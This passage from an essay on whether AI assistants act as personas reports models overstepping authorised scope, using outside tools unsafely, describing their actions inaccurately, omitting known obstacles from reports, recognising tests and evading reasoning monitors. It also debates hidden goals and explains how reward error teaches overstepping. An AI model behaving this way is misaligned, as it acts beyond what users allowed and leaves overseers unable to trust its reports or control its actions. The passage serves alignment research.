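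Other evidence counts against a purely neutral simulator, because the Assistant's preferences also affected text written in the user's voice. Researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the message by stating how the coin had landed. It gave an 88% probability to the side that would select the harmless problem and 1% to the other side. Across many such pairs of tasks, the post-trained model gave a higher probability to the side that would select the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

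A network with preferences of its own would behave like this, but so would a simulator in which the Assistant's traits had spread to other characters. The preference was also the one Anthropic wanted the Assistant to have. So the experiment rules out the simplest version of the simulator view but gives no sign of alien goals.

### Whether a persona would last in a much more capable system

Critics of the persona view expect it to fail when AI systems become much more intelligent than people. A more capable system would be better at noticing that the Assistant is only a character it was trained to play. It might also find interpretations of its training that the developers never considered.

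One critic compared this to a devout man who believes that he is kind because God commands it. If he becomes wiser and loses his faith, he may remain kind but stop obeying the church. His earlier behaviour and his own sincere account of it would not have revealed whether he cared about kindness or obedience. Training an assistant could leave the same ambiguity. The circuits that produce good behaviour might serve something that the developers did not intend, such as making a text consistent, and might stop producing the character's behaviour once the system understood itself better.

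A defender of the persona view replied that a network does not keep its training data and interpret it later. Training changes the network, so any unintended interpretation would already be present as a tendency to generalise that way. Developers could then study the problem in weaker models, like any other failure of generalisation. The defender also asked why current models never reveal such hidden goals, since they can understand the argument and, as they will never become superintelligent, might gain by bargaining now.

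The critic answered that a model might be unable to describe what it wants, just as people raised without any knowledge of sex would still have desires but be confused about them and unable to explain them. This is possible, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because neither a model's denial nor its silence would count against it. The defender's argument from silence is also weak, since post-training may discourage a model from saying such things. Both sides accept that good behaviour in weaker systems may not show what causes it, so they are closer on generalisation than they seem.

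Marks and colleagues also see a risk that much longer reinforcement learning could teach goals that have little to do with any character from pretraining, especially in tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor data. They had not noticed their account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training, but they describe this as an impression rather than a measurement. Good stories about AI in the training data might help by giving later systems a character to build on, but the stories would have to describe an intelligence that their human authors cannot fully imagine.

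### Alignment assessments of current models

AI companies publish reports called system cards, which describe the tests they run before releasing a model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. It compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose a very low alignment risk, so the comparison is only as reassuring as that earlier judgment. Other language models often do much of the grading, and graders from the same family as the model being tested may miss the same problems it does.

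In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's tests led it to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

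Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. But it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had also paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. This restriction limits what a model can do during training, regardless of its character.

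The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Thezvi argues that equal scores from a more capable model mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them.

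The scores alone cannot show whether this is right. A model can recognise a test and still behave the same way elsewhere, but Nardo's impostor would also do well on tests it recognised. So the more often a model can tell it is being tested, the weaker a good score is as evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

### A different character or the usual one going too far

OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra as going too far while doing its assigned work. The model became more persistent and less careful about limits at the same time, and the same training could easily have caused both changes. These failures do not look much like those in the mixture argument, where bad behaviour appears because hostile prompts, a suspicious story or training on harmful answers make a bad character more likely.

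The formula for ideal RLHF shows how this can happen even if the assistant's character isn't malicious. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle and can either stop to ask permission or find a way around it. If the reward model scores a finished task three points higher than a question to the user, and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of going around the obstacle by e³, or about 20. An otherwise decent assistant would learn to overstep because of the error in the reward.

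One could keep the mixture argument by adding an overzealous assistant to the list of personas. That would describe the failure but would not have predicted it, and one could explain any other failure by adding another persona. It would also remove the argument's practical lesson, that developers should look for rare characters far from the Assistant, because an overzealous assistant would be close to the intended one and would appear during ordinary use.

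The 53-trait study gives some support to this reading. In both small models Zeng and colleagues examined, all nine traits connected with carrying out tasks were already strong without steering. They included being resourceful, autonomous, goal-oriented and opportunistic. These traits belong to the usual assistant, unlike evil, which the team had to bring out with a borrowed vector. But the same list includes being ethical, so the result does not show that one of these traits will override another.

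The inaccurate reports are harder to explain by persistence alone. A reward model that gives higher scores to reports of success would encourage a model to leave out problems, which again requires no change of character. The persona account offers a second explanation. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive in other situations, as though learning to cheat had changed their character more broadly. If training rewarded GPT-6.1 for ignoring limits, it might have gradually made the Assistant more inclined to ignore limits and hide it, without switching to another character.

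A developer with access to the weights could test whether another character takes over when the model oversteps by measuring the model's position on its Assistant Axis as it works. If one does, the model's activations should move away from the Assistant before it oversteps, and capping them along the axis should make overstepping rarer. If the usual Assistant is responsible, the position should hardly change, and capping would not reduce the overstepping.
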